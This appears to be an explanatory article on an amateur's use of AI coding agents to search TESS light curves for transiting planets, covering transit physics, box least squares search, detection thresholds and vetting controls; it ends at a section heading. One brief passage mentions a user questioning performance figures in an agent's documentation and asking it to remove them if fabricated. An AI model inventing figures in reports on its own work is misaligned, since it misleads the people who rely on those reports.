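# How Pavlo Rabtsevych used Claude Code to search TESS data for transiting planets

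## Transits, TESS data and coding agents

In September 2026 Pavlo Rabtsevych, a 28-year-old product manager living in Spain, used AI coding agents to search public data from NASA's Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite (TESS), a space telescope, for planets around other stars. (Most press reports spell his name Pavel Rabtsevich.) He had no formal training in astronomy and no telescope. By his count, the data covered more than 126,000 stars. His search led him to TIC 4206066, a star a little smaller than the Sun and about 116 light-years away. The star dims very slightly every 3.18 days, and a second, weaker pattern repeats every 11.13 days. A planet could explain either pattern.

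No astronomer had confirmed either planet when the story reached the press in October 2026. Rabtsevych found the evidence for the second one less convincing, according to *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?* (Wright, 2026). *Claude Code помог найти возможную экзопланету в архиве NASA* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, called the 3.18-day signal a candidate and warned that even dips at the times Rabtsevych had forecast for November would not be final proof.

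### How a planet dims its star

Most planets around other stars are too faint and too close to a bright star for a telescope to see directly. But if a planet's orbit is nearly edge-on as seen from Earth, the planet passes in front of its star once per orbit and blocks a little of its light. Astronomers call this a transit. It appears in a light curve, a plot of the star's brightness over time, as a shallow dip that usually lasts a few hours and repeats every orbit. The time between dips is the period, the length of the planet's year. Most planets never transit as seen from Earth. An observer at a random spot in the galaxy would have about a 1 in 200 chance of seeing Earth transit the Sun.

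The depth of the dip is a ratio of two areas. The planet covers a disc of area π × (planet radius)², the star shows a disc of area π × (star radius)², and π cancels:

depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

Jupiter's radius is about a tenth of the Sun's, so Jupiter crossing the Sun would block about 1% of the light. Earth's radius is about 1/109 of the Sun's, so Earth would block about (1/109)², or 84 parts per million.

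Small planets are hard to find because the depth of the dip depends on the square of the planet's width. Jupiter is 11 times as wide as Earth, so its dip is about 120 times as deep. Measurements of even a perfectly steady star scatter, because the number of photons that arrive varies randomly and the telescope adds errors. For a star too faint for the naked eye but easy to see in a small telescope, the scatter in TESS data is roughly 200 parts per million even after an hour of averaging. Jupiter's dip is much larger than that, but Earth's is smaller. To detect a small planet, astronomers stack many transits. If the noise is random, stacking four times as many transits halves the uncertainty.

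Catalogue entries for real planets follow the formula closely. The Czech transit database, in var.astro.cz's *TOI-4201 b (Exoplanet, Confirmed)*, gives that planet 1.22 times Jupiter's radius and its star 0.63 times the Sun's. The ratio of the radii is therefore about 1.9 times Jupiter's ratio to the Sun, the predicted depth is a little under 4%, and the database lists 3.8%. (The match is rarely exact, partly because a star's disc is brighter in the middle than at the edge.)

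Transiting planets are much easier to detect around small stars. *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate in the Nearby M-Dwarf Binary GJ 774* (Tripp, 2026) describes a dip of 365 parts per million from a possible planet 0.70 times as wide as Earth. The same object would block about 41 parts per million of the Sun's light.

The transit depth gives only the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's, so calculating the planet's size requires the star's size. The result also depends on which star the planet orbits. GJ 774 is a pair of stars less than one TESS pixel apart, and the telescope records their light largely together. The brighter star dims by 365 parts per million if the planet orbits it, but Tripp calculates that the fainter star would have to dim by 1,089 parts per million to produce the same total loss of light. Tripp thinks the brighter star is the more likely host but could not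 rule out the other.

### What TESS records

TESS has orbited Earth since 2018, and astronomers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) operate it. Its four cameras together watch one long strip of sky for about 27 days and then turn to the next. Each strip, along with the data collected during that time, is called a sector. Sectors are numbered in order, and MIT's *TESS Input Catalog* page lists 97 to 107 under the mission's eighth year and 108 to 121 under its ninth.

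A planet with a period of 3.18 days transits eight or nine times in 27 days, and one with a period of 11.13 days transits two or three times. Astronomers typically want at least three dips before they trust a signal, according to *Astronomers Find 10000 Potential New Exoplanets*, an article in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. A single sector is therefore barely enough for the longer of Rabtsevych's two periods. But TESS returns to the same regions of sky, and many stars have measurements from several sectors, sometimes years apart. TIC 4206066, for example, has older data from 2018 and 2020.

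The telescope cannot send every pixel to the ground at full speed, so it sends its data in two main forms. One is a small cut-out of the image for each selected star, sent every two minutes, which gives a finely sampled light curve. *The TESS Input Catalog and Candidate Target List* (Stassun, 2018) states the requirement behind this selection, which is to search more than 200,000 stars for planets smaller than 2.5 Earth radii with periods under ten days.

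The selection starts from the TESS Input Catalog (TIC), a list of about 1.5 billion stars and other objects. MIT describes a subset of about 9.5 million likely targets, mainly stars that are fairly bright and less than five times as wide as the Sun, plus a special list of cool dwarfs. A score ranks them by brightness, radius, contaminating light from neighbours and the number of sectors in which TESS will observe them. *The Revised TESS Input Catalog and Candidate Target List* (2019) describes this ranking and the catalogue, rebuilt with star measurements from the European satellite Gaia.

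TESS also saves full-frame images, which show everything in the cameras' view. It took one every 30 minutes in its first two years, then every 10 minutes, and since 2022 every 200 seconds. Anyone can measure a star's brightness across these images to build a light curve that the mission never planned. The T16 project, which Eos describes, searched more than 54 million stars this way using only the first year of images. Some were 16 times fainter than the stars in a typical TESS search. The early images provide fewer measurements of each transit. A two-hour transit, about as long as the dips that repeat every 3.18 days at TIC 4206066, spans 60 of the two-minute measurements, 36 of the 200-second images and only 4 of the half-hourly ones.

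Anyone can download the images, light curves and catalogue from the Mikulski Archive for Space Telescopes (MAST), even without a university post. MIT gives each object a permanent TIC number and never reuses it, so a program can use a number such as "TIC 4206066" to collect a star's measurements from different years and look up its estimated radius.

### From a dip to a confirmed planet

Many things besides planets make a star appear to dim. Two stars may eclipse each other, or a star may pulsate. A pair of eclipsing stars in the background may leak light into the same pixel as the target star. Astronomers call these dips false positives because they are real but not caused by a planet. A false alarm is a dip that noise or the instrument produces, for example when stray light from the Earth or Moon enters a camera.

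In the official search for planets, SPOC software works mainly on the two-minute data, and MIT's Quick-Look Pipeline works on the full-frame images. A strong enough repeating dip becomes a "threshold-crossing event". Automated triage discards the obvious failures, and a team of people inspects the rest. Signals that the team judges to be likely planets become TESS Objects of Interest, or TOIs. The first candidate at the star TOI 2000, for example, is TOI 2000.01. The TESS Science Office at MIT manages the TOI list and revises it as new data arrive. Each entry has a status: planet candidate, confirmed planet (if TESS found it) or known planet (if someone had found it before TESS). Entries that fail later checks are reclassified as false positives or false alarms.

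People outside the mission can submit signals as community TOIs on ExoFOP, a NASA-funded website where observers share results, and some of these later receive official numbers. Other signals are on neither the official list nor the community one. Tripp, an independent researcher in Salt Lake City, found that this was true of the dip at GJ 774 as of October 2026, even though it had crossed SPOC's threshold.

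*NASA AI Model That Found 370 Exoplanets Now Digs Into TESS Data* (2026) defines a candidate as a signal that is likely to be a planet but still needs observations from other telescopes. The article reports that an AI model named ExoMiner++ identified 7,000 candidates in TESS data. Wright omits the word "candidate" and calls them "around 7,000 exoplanets".

The most direct way to confirm a transiting planet is to measure its pull on the star. As the two circle their common centre of mass, the star moves slightly towards Earth and away again, which shifts its spectrum back and forth. The size of the shift gives the planet's mass, which rules out a second star. The T16 team, which includes Roth and Hartman (2026), listed 10,091 new candidates. They measured the mass behind one of their signals with a Magellan telescope in Chile and found a hot Jupiter, a giant planet very close to its star.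 Where such measurements are impractical, astronomers can calculate the total probability of the non-planet explanations and call a planet "validated" if it is below a threshold, usually around 1%. Tripp obtained 26% for GJ 774, mostly because of doubt over which star is the host, and does not treat the planet as validated.

One candidate at a star can be confirmed while another remains unconfirmed. The NASA Exoplanet Archive's *TOI-4405 Overview* lists a confirmed planet with a period of 5.92 days and a 1.36-Earth-radius object closer to the star that has been a candidate since 2022. Candidates can also turn out to be false positives. Raetz (2026), in *TOI-4000 .01 (Exoplanet, Candidate)*, notes that the object was reclassified as a false positive on 14 December 2025, although the entry's heading still has the old status.

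Better search software alone will not clear the long backlog of candidates. Kevin Hardegree-Ullman of the NASA Exoplanet Science Institute told Wright that there are too many candidates for the available telescopes, and that planet hunters compete with all other astronomers for time on them. He also said that some stars are too faint for today's instruments to measure anything beyond the dip in brightness.

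### What a coding agent does

Rabtsevych used three AI tools: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and TypeSafe's Jev. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent writes a program, runs it on the user's computer, reads the results or error messages, and changes the program until it works. In data analysis, the program does the measuring, while the AI model decides what the program should contain and what to try next, with as much or as little direction as the user chooses to give.

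Ballyhoura Observatory's *My ideas on Generative AI use in Astronomy* includes a complete log of such work by an amateur astronomer who is also a professional software engineer. In October 2025, the astronomer first asked Claude Code for an application that would measure a star's brightness across a folder of telescope images. Claude Code produced a basic working version. Over about 50 prompts, the astronomer pasted in error messages and asked for automatic selection of steady comparison stars, a wider search area around the target because the image coordinates were slightly off, and faster code. The finished program plotted a transit of the known planet TrES-3b.

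In a late prompt, Rabtsevych questioned some performance figures in the agent's documentation and wrote, "If fabricated, please remove it." An agent can write a sound program and still describe it wrongly, so someone has to check the documentation as well as the code.

A search for unknown planets follows the same pattern on a larger scale. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* presented two amateurs who had used its tools on public telescope data. According to 凤凰网's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the OpenAI post, one of them, OpenAI engineer Kevin Bond, had Codex compare several published search methods, combine them into one program, and repeatedly test and revise the code. The program searched data on about 100,000 stars from Kepler, the NASA telescope that preceded TESS, and flagged more than 200 signals. Ten belonged to planets that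 astronomers had already confirmed, which Bond took as a sign that the search worked. An astronomer at the SETI Institute reran the search and recovered the two signals that Bond had singled out. The rerun is good evidence that the dips are in the data, but weaker evidence of what caused them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026), none of the new candidates from either amateur had been confirmed by 27 November.

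Asking a chatbot a question is a different exercise. A chatbot with no access to files or programs can only compose an answer from its training and from the text in front of it. If someone asks it whether a particular star dims every three days, it has measured nothing. An agent can download the light curve and compute the answer, and it leaves behind code that another person can read and run again. (Many chatbots can now run code as well, and to that extent they work as agents.)

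A coding agent also differs from a classifier, the kind of AI that astronomers have used on light curves for years. Researchers build a classifier by training a model on thousands of signals with known causes until it can tell the classes apart. According to NASA, the developers of one such classifier, ExoMiner++, trained it on Kepler and TESS data to separate real transits from look-alikes. A classifier does one narrow job, and its developers can count its mistakes on signals it has not seen before. A coding agent has no special training on light curves, but it can use its broad knowledge of programming and published methods to assemble a search from existing parts. Those parts may include a classifier, since ExoMiner++ is free to download. Hardegree-Ullman expects people to use agents in much this way, combining public code for searching and basic vetting, but doubts that agents will help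 much with confirmation.

The distinction is less clear when people ask an agent to judge a signal as well as write code. The volunteer project Wanderers tested this use and reports the results on its web page, *volunteer AI agents searching the sky*. The organisers gave agents 100 TESS signals whose known origins were hidden from them. Single agents were right on 83 to 86% of the signals, below the standard the project had set in advance, and an existing automated tool was right on 80%. With only 100 signals, each figure is uncertain by five to eight percentage points, so the agents' lead over the existing tool could be due to chance.

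## The instructions and the division of work

Almost everything known about how Rabtsevych directed his AI tools comes from him. He described the work in a thread on X on 7 October 2026 and in an interview with Wright, whose article appeared two days later. He also posted a forecast of the star's next dips on Zenodo, a public repository for research files (record 23175179). Several other news sites then retold the story secondhand, and their versions differ.

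### From the search to the announcement

Wright dates the search to September 2026. Rabtsevych began with TESS measurements of one narrow strip of sky, taken between November 2025 and early January 2026. He gave them to the AI tools and narrowed the list of possible planets until he settled on one around the star TIC 4206066. He then fetched the star's measurements from 2018 and 2020 and found dips with the same 3.18-day spacing. In 74 tests with Claude Code, he tried to disprove his hypothesis. He sent a report to MIT and asked for TESS to observe the star when it next turned to that part of the sky. The request had been approved by the time Wright's article appeared.

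He told Wright that the search and the tests took about two weeks in all, but the article gives no start or end date. Jev, one of his three tools, became available in early access on 14 September, according to *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the launch post by the founder of TypeSafe. If Rabtsevych used Jev from the first day and had no access before the launch, his two weeks ended on 28 September at the earliest, leaving at most 11 days for the report to MIT and the approval. If he started using Jev partway through, he could have begun the search earlier in the month.

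The order of the steps matters more than the dates. If Rabtsevych picked the star from the newest data alone before opening the older measurements, the older data are a fair test, since they didn't influence his choice. If he looked at all three sets while choosing among candidates, they agree partly because he selected for agreement. Tripp addresses this problem in the paper on GJ 774, explaining that the 2026 data played no part in the official search or in Tripp's selection of the star. Those data show a dip of 304 ± 43 parts per million at the predicted times. For TIC 4206066, the evidence for the order of events is Wright's retelling of what Rabtsevych said.

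*A Claude Code segítségével felfedezhettek egy új bolygót*, a Hungarian news report published by PCWPlus.hu on 13 October, quotes the first line of Rabtsevych's X thread: "I think I found a planet nobody knew existed". He added that the planet had gone unnoticed in NASA's data for seven years. Elsewhere on X the day he posted the thread, he was more careful. He wrote that the case would get "a lot more serious" if the star dimmed on time in November, and promised to post the result if it did not. The forecast appeared on Zenodo the same week, more than three weeks before the new observations were due to start on 31 October.

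### What he asked for

The exact wording of Rabtsevych's instructions is unknown. In Wright's paraphrase, he prompted the tools to look for patterns of dimming that could indicate planets. Writing a program to do this also requires deciding which periods to try, how to remove the star's own slow changes in brightness, and how deep a dip must be compared with the noise to count. He may have specified all of this himself or left it to the agents, which can fill such gaps from published methods.

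He was clearer about what happened after the first attempt. He told Wright that he "didn't take the models' first answers" and pushed them "round after round" to improve their methods. This is a sensible way to use a coding agent. The amateur at Ballyhoura Observatory needed about 50 prompts even for a much simpler program.

Whether the rounds improved the search depends on how he measured improvement. If a new version of the program recovers more of the known planets in the same data, it is probably better, and that judgement doesn't depend on the new finds. But a version that only produces a more exciting list may have become better at producing dips from noise, and data from 126,000 stars contain a lot of noise. Faisal (2026) points out in *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra* that Kevin Bond's search of Kepler data passed a check against known planets. Neither Wright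 nor the shorter reports mention such a check in Rabtsevych's search.

He also said that he checked the models' output against other models. He might have asked a second model to read the first one's code, to write its own program for the same data, or just to say whether a conclusion looked right. If two separately written programs find the same dip, a simple programming error is unlikely to be the cause, although both programs may rely on the same faulty library or unsuitable method. Agreement from a model that sees only the conclusion is weak evidence, because that model hasn't analyzed the data. None of these checks can show what causes the dip.

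### What he decided and what the tools did

Rabtsevych said he made the decisions. He told Wright that he chose the tests, "judged whether a result was strong enough", and picked the results worth keeping. He called it "a search I planned". He credited the tools with the scale and speed of the work, and said he could not have processed a data set this large without them. He recalled that his job had meant building endless spreadsheets only a couple of years earlier.

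The arrangement is close to a product manager's usual work. He sets the aim, looks at the results and decides whether they are good enough, while someone else writes the code. Judging the results is the hard part for a person with no training in astronomy. He can ask for a test that would expose a pair of eclipsing stars, and the agent will run a test and report a pass. But he would need to know how the test should be done to notice if the agent did it badly.

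His statement also leaves open who thought of the tests. A user can decide which tests to run by picking from a list of standard checks on a planet candidate, which an agent can write within seconds if asked, or by reading the literature for a week and writing the list alone.

Wright reports that he gave the data to all three tools but doesn't say which tool did which part of the search. The reports attribute only the 74 tests to a single tool, Claude Code. They name no separate task for Codex. It is the same kind of tool as Claude Code, so it could have written the search program, written a rival version or reviewed Claude Code's work.

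Jev is a different kind of system, and its limits restrict what it could have done. Almeida describes a model that takes in unstructured information and returns decisions in a fixed format, with probabilities. It generates no text, so it cannot write a program. A developer sends it information and questions with set types of answer, such as a choice from a list or a score. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) adds that, according to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic.

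Finding a faint dip that repeats every 3.18 days is entirely arithmetic, so Jev almost certainly did not find the signal in the raw brightness measurements, even though Wright lists it first among the tools that received the data. Jev would be better suited to sorting signals. A program written by one of the coding agents could measure each signal and describe it in a few lines, and Jev could then choose between "looks like a transit" and "looks like something else".

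The price and speed would allow this. Botmonster Tech lists Jev at $0.042 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often less than a word), with a response time of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. At those rates, processing a 1,000-token description of each of 126,000 stars, one at a time, would cost about $5 in total and take between 3.5 and 17.5 hours. There is no report that Rabtsevych used Jev this way. If he did, it would matter how often Jev rejects a real planet, but TypeSafe has published no model card, the document in which developers usually describe how they tested a model and where it fails.

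Claude Code works with more than one Claude model, and Wright, PCWPlus.hu and Darth Sahara do not name the one Rabtsevych used. They do not name the model behind Codex either. Models differ in how reliably they carry out long tasks, so another person who gave Claude Code the same instructions might end up with a noticeably better or worse program.

### How the press retold it

The reports disagree on whether AI found the star. Wright says the tools found it by searching the data. Darth Sahara says Rabtsevych noticed the star and then used the three tools to check his hypothesis, and PCWPlus.hu begins the story in much the same way. Wright's version is more likely to be right. Wright interviewed Rabtsevych, while the Russian and Hungarian articles drew on reports by XDA and Cybernews. Rabtsevych's remark about a planned search through 126,000 stars also makes little sense if he had spotted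 the star first.

They also differ on who deserves the credit. *Grâce à Claude Code, cet internaute affirme avoir trouvé « une planète »* (Coirault, 2026), an article on the French site Journal du Geek, credits only Claude Code in its headline and summary. PCWPlus.hu names Codex and Jev, but ends by suggesting that a confirmed planet would be one more discovery for Claude. Nothing Rabtsevych told Wright suggests that Claude Code did more of the search than Codex. The emphasis on Claude may come from the 74 tests.

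Coirault reports that NASA agreed to give Rabtsevych an observing slot on TESS. Wright says more specifically that the request went to MIT. Three days after Coirault's article, Carballeda (2026) announced on the same French site, in the headline of *Depuis son bureau avec l'aide de l'IA, ce chercheur indépendant*, that an independent researcher had just discovered a new planet. TESS had not yet observed the star again, and the object was still a candidate, as it had been on 7 October.

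Pavlo Rabtsevych is the Ukrainian form of his name. The Russian form is Pavel Rabtsevich, which his X account uses and Darth Sahara prints in Cyrillic as Павел Рабцевич. Any later posts or papers by him could appear under either spelling.

### What he has not published

Rabtsevych does not appear to have published his prompts, session transcripts or code. The public has the X thread, a few images, the forecast and his answers to Wright. The Ballyhoura amateur, by contrast, published every prompt, so readers can see where the person caught a problem and where the agent went ahead unsupervised.

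Without similar records, readers cannot tell which agent wrote the program that found the signal, how many versions came before it, how many stars reached Rabtsevych's shortlist, or why he dropped the others. He judged whether results were "strong enough", but he may have set that standard before or after he saw them. It is also unclear whether the 74 tests are all the tests he ran or only the ones he kept, and whether Claude Code could have seen the data he meant to hide from it.

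Rabtsevych's account is reasonable evidence of what he intended and the order in which he worked. He says he tried to disprove the planet, and his public promise to report a failure fits that. But even an honest and careful person can describe a search accurately without knowing that its code contains a serious error. The number of tests doesn't help much either, because 74 checks that use the same badly prepared light curve can all pass because of the same flaw in the data.

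Tripp also works outside any institution, but the GJ 774 paper includes a written method, which gives other people much more to work with. Tripp names the tests and reports the results as numbers. In one test, Tripp shuffled the timing of the 2026 data to make 105 scrambled versions, and none produced a dip as deep as the real one. Tripp thinks the planet orbits the brighter star, but also reports a result that a sceptical reader can use against that conclusion. In the 2026 data, about 40% of the missing light seems to come from the position of the fainter star, and the paper doesn't explain why.

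The missing code weakens the claim about the search more than the claim about the star. TESS data on TIC 4206066 are public, so an astronomer can download them and look for a dip every 3.18 days without knowing how Rabtsevych found it. But an astronomer would need his program to work out why this star stood out among 126,000, or how many equally good signals the program missed.

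## The search of 126,000 light curves

Rabtsevych has shared only two details about the search: roughly when TESS took the data and how many stars they covered. No report names the software, the search method or the type of light curve he used. Astronomers have a standard way to search for transits, and a coding agent that draws on published methods would probably build something close to it, but it is unknown whether his agents followed it at every step.

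### Which stars and which data

Wright links the data to MIT's page for Sector 98 and dates them from November 2025 to early January 2026. That span is at least 32 days, counting from 30 November to 1 January, but a sector normally lasts about 27. Either Rabtsevych used more than one sector or Sector 98 was unusually long. A long sector is plausible because MIT lists only 11 sectors in the mission's eighth year, compared with 13 in the first. A longer stretch of data helps a search, since 54 days contain about twice as many transits as 27.

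Most of his 126,000 light curves must have come from the full-frame images. TESS records no more than about 20,000 stars per sector at two-minute intervals, so even two sectors would supply only about 40,000 light curves.

Those images contain far more stars than he searched. *The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) used 83.7 million light curves from the mission's first 13 sectors, or about 6.4 million per sector. Rabtsevych's 126,000 stars would be about 2% of one sector's worth. He or his agents must have picked a subset or downloaded a collection that someone else had already limited.

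Roth and colleagues count at least twelve projects that turn full-frame images into light curves. The SPOC team's project comes closest to his figure, with up to about 160,000 selected stars per sector. But he could also have used a larger collection, such as the one from MIT's Quick-Look Pipeline, and kept only the brighter stars.

Anyone repeating the search needs to know which collection he used. Each project adds up the light from a different set of pixels around the star and corrects for instrument errors in its own way, so the same star can look steadier in one collection than in another. A shallow dip that appears in only one collection may come from the processing.

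### Cleaning and flattening the light curves

A standard search starts by downloading the light curves and discarding bad measurements. In its first year, TESS stopped observing for about three hours at the end of each 13.7-day orbit to send data to Earth. It also fired its thrusters every 2.5 days to slow the spinning wheels that keep it pointed, which briefly shook the images. A program that keeps the measurements taken during these firings may report false planets with a 2.5-day period around many stars.

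Next, the program has to remove slow changes in the star's own brightness, a step astronomers call detrending. Dark spots that rotate in and out of view can change a star's brightness by 1% (10,000 parts per million) over several days. A small planet may block only a few hundred parts per million of the star's light.

A simple method is to divide each measurement by the median brightness over the surrounding day. A two-hour transit takes up too little of the day to affect the median much, so the dip remains after the division. With a three-hour window, the median would fall during the transit too, and the division would erase most of the dip. A week-long window would preserve the dip but also leave wiggles that can cause false detections.

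The T16 search used a more elaborate method. Its software first modelled how each star's measured brightness varied with time, the star's position on the detector and the detector's temperature, and subtracted the result. It then compared each star with 200 others on the same detector and subtracted the patterns they shared, since unrelated stars are unlikely to brighten and fade together. Roth and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this second correction typically makes a planet's radius look about 10% too small. The depth of the dip depends on the square of the radius, so the correction removes about 19% of it. A giant planet would still be easy to find, but a small one could drop below the detection limit.

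### How box least squares finds a repeating dip

Transits are easy to find if an astronomer already knows the planet's period. The astronomer folds the light curve, cutting it into pieces one period long and laying them on top of each other. The dips then line up and the noise averages out, whereas folding at a wrong period scatters the dips so that they blur into the background.

Box least squares (BLS) tries thousands of periods. At each one, it fits box-shaped dips, with flat bottoms and vertical sides, at many positions and widths. It then calculates how much better each dip fits the data than a flat line.

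Let xᵢ be each brightness measurement minus the average for the star. Each measurement has a weight wᵢ, which is larger for more precise measurements, and the weights add up to 1. For any given box, the program computes two sums over the measurements inside it:

r = Σ wᵢ

s = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here r is the share of the data inside the box, and s is negative if the star is fainter there than on average. The depth of the best-fitting box and its score are:

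depth = −s / [r(1 − r)]

score = s² / [r(1 − r)]

The score is how much the box reduces the average squared error of the fit. Suppose a light curve has ten equally precise measurements. The two inside the box are 990 and the other eight are 1,000. Then r is 2/10, or 0.2. The average is 998, so s is 0.2 × (990 − 998), or −1.6. The depth is 1.6 / 0.16 = 10, which matches the difference between 1,000 and 990. The score is 16, the full variance of the data, because the box fits perfectly.

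In outline, the whole search looks like this:

```
for each star:
    remove bad measurements and slow variation
    best_score = 0
    for each trial period P:
        fold the light curve at P
        for each trial start time and duration:
            r = sum of weights inside the box
            s = sum of weight * (brightness - average) inside the box
            score = s^2 / (r * (1 - r))
            if s < 0 and score > best_score:
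                best_score = score
                save P, start time, duration and depth
    compute the signal-to-noise ratio of the saved dip
sort the stars by signal-to-noise ratio
```

The trial periods have to be close together because errors add up from one orbit to the next. If the true period is three days and the trial period is five minutes too long, the predicted transit is 85 minutes late by the 18th one, and two-hour dips no longer line up. To keep the error below half an hour over 54 days, a program needs about 8,000 trial periods between half a day and 13 days. It also tries several durations and, for a typical period, 100 to 200 start times, for a total of roughly 10 million boxes per star.

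An agent asked to look for planets in TESS data would very likely choose BLS or a similar algorithm, since free Python libraries include BLS. The T16 search used CETRA, a newer program that looks for individual dips and then for a period that connects them. Its main advantage is speed, because it runs on graphics processors. The team then ran BLS at the period CETRA found, and at half, twice and three times that period, to help distinguish planets from pairs of eclipsing stars.

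A reader can check one star without writing any code by using the NASA Exoplanet Archive's free online service, which runs BLS on an uploaded light curve and displays the data folded at the strongest periods.

### Signal and noise

A high BLS score could come from a real dip or from a few unlucky measurements, so astronomers compare the depth of the dip with the uncertainty of its measurement:

signal-to-noise ratio = (depth / noise) × √n

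The noise here is the scatter of a single measurement, and n is the number of measurements taken during transits.

Take a planet 1.7 times as wide as Earth that crosses a star the size of the Sun every three days, for two hours each time. It blocks about 250 parts per million of the light. Assume that TESS takes an image every 200 seconds without interruption, and that the scatter is 850 parts per million per image, which averages down to 200 over an hour. Each transit then covers 36 images. In a 27-day sector there are nine transits and 324 images:

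(250 / 850) × √324 = 5.3

Over 54 days there are 18 transits and 648 images, and the ratio rises to 7.5.

The formula assumes that each error is independent of the last. In practice, if the telescope's pointing drifts for an hour, all the measurements in that hour may be wrong in the same direction, and averaging them doesn't help. Astronomers call this red noise, and the mixture of red noise and ordinary random noise pink noise. A more cautious formula adds the red noise separately:

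signal-to-noise ratio = depth / √(noise² / n + red noise² / number of transits)

If the light curve in the example has red noise of just 50 parts per million, the 54-day ratio falls from 7.5 to about 7.1, the limit that astronomers used for Kepler.

### Why a wide search needs a high threshold

In a single test, a ratio of 3 would be persuasive, because random noise produces a dip that strong only about once in 740 tests. But searching about 100,000 stars with 10 million boxes for each takes about 10¹² tests, and noise can produce a false alarm in any of them. The table gives the number of false alarms to expect if the noise is purely random and follows a bell curve.

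| Threshold | Chance that noise passes one trial | Expected false alarms in 10¹² trials |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1.35 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 290,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 990 |
| 7.1 | 1 in 1.6 trillion | 0.6 |

At a threshold of 5, random noise would cause almost three false alarms per star in a search of 100,000 stars. The Kepler team chose 7.1 so that noise would cause no more than about one false alarm in the whole search, and SPOC uses the same limit for TESS. The signal that Tripp studied at GJ 774 scored 7.95 in the SPOC search.

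Neighbouring boxes share most of their measurements, so there are fewer independent trials than boxes. This hardly changes the threshold. With a tenth as many trials, it would be about 6.8 for the same number of false alarms. For a search of 19 million stars, it would be about 7.8.

The bigger problem is that real noise doesn't follow a bell curve. Stray light, pointing errors and pulsating stars produce large dips much more often than the table predicts, so the T16 team required a ratio of at least 10, calculated with pink noise. A signal at 7.5 could still be a planet, but an astronomer would want other evidence for it.

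The reports don't give the threshold that Rabtsevych used, which would be a serious gap if the newest data were his only evidence. His older data and his November forecast matter so much because once a search has fixed the star, the period and the transit time, a later check on independent data involves only one trial. A dip with a ratio of 3 at the predicted time is therefore much better evidence than a dip with a ratio of 5 that a program picked from a trillion boxes.

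### From a ranked list to a shortlist

BLS returns a best-fitting box for every star, including stars without planets. A standard search sorts the results by signal-to-noise ratio, discards everything below the threshold and compares the rest with catalogues of known planets and eclipsing stars. The comparison has to allow for periods that are off by a factor of two. If two similar stars orbit each other every six days and each eclipses the other once per orbit, there is a dip every three days, and BLS may report three days as the period.

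A program can also compare the signals with each other. If dozens of stars on the same detector have the same period and dim at the same moment, the cause is almost certainly the instrument, so the T16 software deleted such groups. When stars within two arcminutes of each other shared a signal, the software kept only the one with the strongest dip, since the others were probably picking up its light.

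In its first batch, the volunteer project Wanderers searched 1,998 stars and found 23 strong repeating signals, none of which turned out to be a planet candidate. Seventeen were pulsating stars, three were errors in the data, one was a pair of eclipsing stars, one had inconsistent dips and one was light from a neighbouring star. At the same rate, 126,000 stars would produce about 1,450 strong signals. The number in Rabtsevych's search could be very different, since it depends on the types of star and the threshold, but he probably had to reject many more signals than he could have studied closely in two weeks.

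Removing known planets doesn't guarantee that the remaining signals are new. The T16 list includes 3,338 candidates around stars bright enough for the official searches. Roth and colleagues found that those searches had already flagged the vast majority as threshold-crossing events, yet 2,479 had never become TOIs. Most of those weren't explicitly marked as failures. A person who checks a signal only against confirmed planets and TOIs can therefore think it is new when official software flagged it years ago. Someone may also have rejected it for a good reason.

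### Testing a search on known answers

Two standard checks show how well a search works. The simpler one is counting how many known planets it finds. Data from the first 13 TESS sectors cover 3,549 TOIs, an average of more than 270 per sector, so Rabtsevych's strip of sky probably contained plenty of test cases. A program that missed most of those with strong signals would clearly be faulty.

Astronomers can also test a search of TESS data against Kepler's results. Kepler watched one field for four years with a larger telescope than those on TESS, so astronomers already know much about which stars there have transiting planets. *ExoVetter and a TESS Exoplanet Transit Search of Kepler Stars* (Cowing 2026) describes a search tested this way and introduces a free Python package that calculates and plots standard checks on a signal.

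The T16 search shows how a known-planet control can reveal where a search loses signals. CETRA found the correct period for 2,095 TOIs, and 1,629 of those signals passed the threshold of 10. But the final list omitted 766 of the 1,629, or 47%. The machine-learning classifier had accepted 709 of the missing signals. Human reviewers later rejected 72 of those, and automatic tests for contamination, suspicious periods and excessive size rejected the other 637. Of the 766 omitted signals, 166 were known false positives and were rightly rejected, but 86 were confirmed planets.

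Each extra filter can remove real planets from a shortlist as well as false positives. If Rabtsevych's agents added filters during repeated rounds, he would have needed a control after each round to see whether the filters were removing real planets.

Known planets are an imperfect test because earlier searches were already able to find them. The other control, injection and recovery, avoids this problem. An astronomer adds artificial transits of planets with chosen sizes and periods to real light curves, then runs the entire search on them. If the program finds 90 out of 100 artificial planets of one size but only 20 out of 100 of a smaller size, the astronomer knows how far to trust the search at each size. The astronomer has to add the transits before detrending, because otherwise the test can't detect a smoothing window that erases them.

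Roth and colleagues did not run a full injection test. They added thousands of artificial transits to light curves to train their classifiers, but kept only those CETRA had found with the correct period, so the artificial transits can't show how many planets CETRA misses. The search had taken about six months, and a full test would have required repeating it several times.

At the T16 team's speed, a far smaller search of 126,000 stars would take less than seven hours. Two or three days is perhaps more realistic, because the newer images were taken nine times as often. A test on a sample of a few thousand stars would take an hour or two. A coding agent could have written such a test, and Rabtsevych could have run it within his two weeks. He has not reported either control.

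Both controls measure what a search misses. To measure false alarms, astronomers can turn the light curves upside down, so that real transits become bumps, and search again. Any planet the program then detects is a false alarm. They can also scramble the data in time. Repeating the test more often makes it more precise. If 100 scrambled versions produce no false alarm, the true rate is probably below 3%, but it could still be 1% or 2%. Tripp gives a limit of 3%, with 95% confidence, for the chance of a false alarm at GJ 774. If the noise were random and followed a bell curve, the chance for that star would be about one in 100 million, but real TESS noise doesn't satisfy that assumption.

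### Other searches of public data

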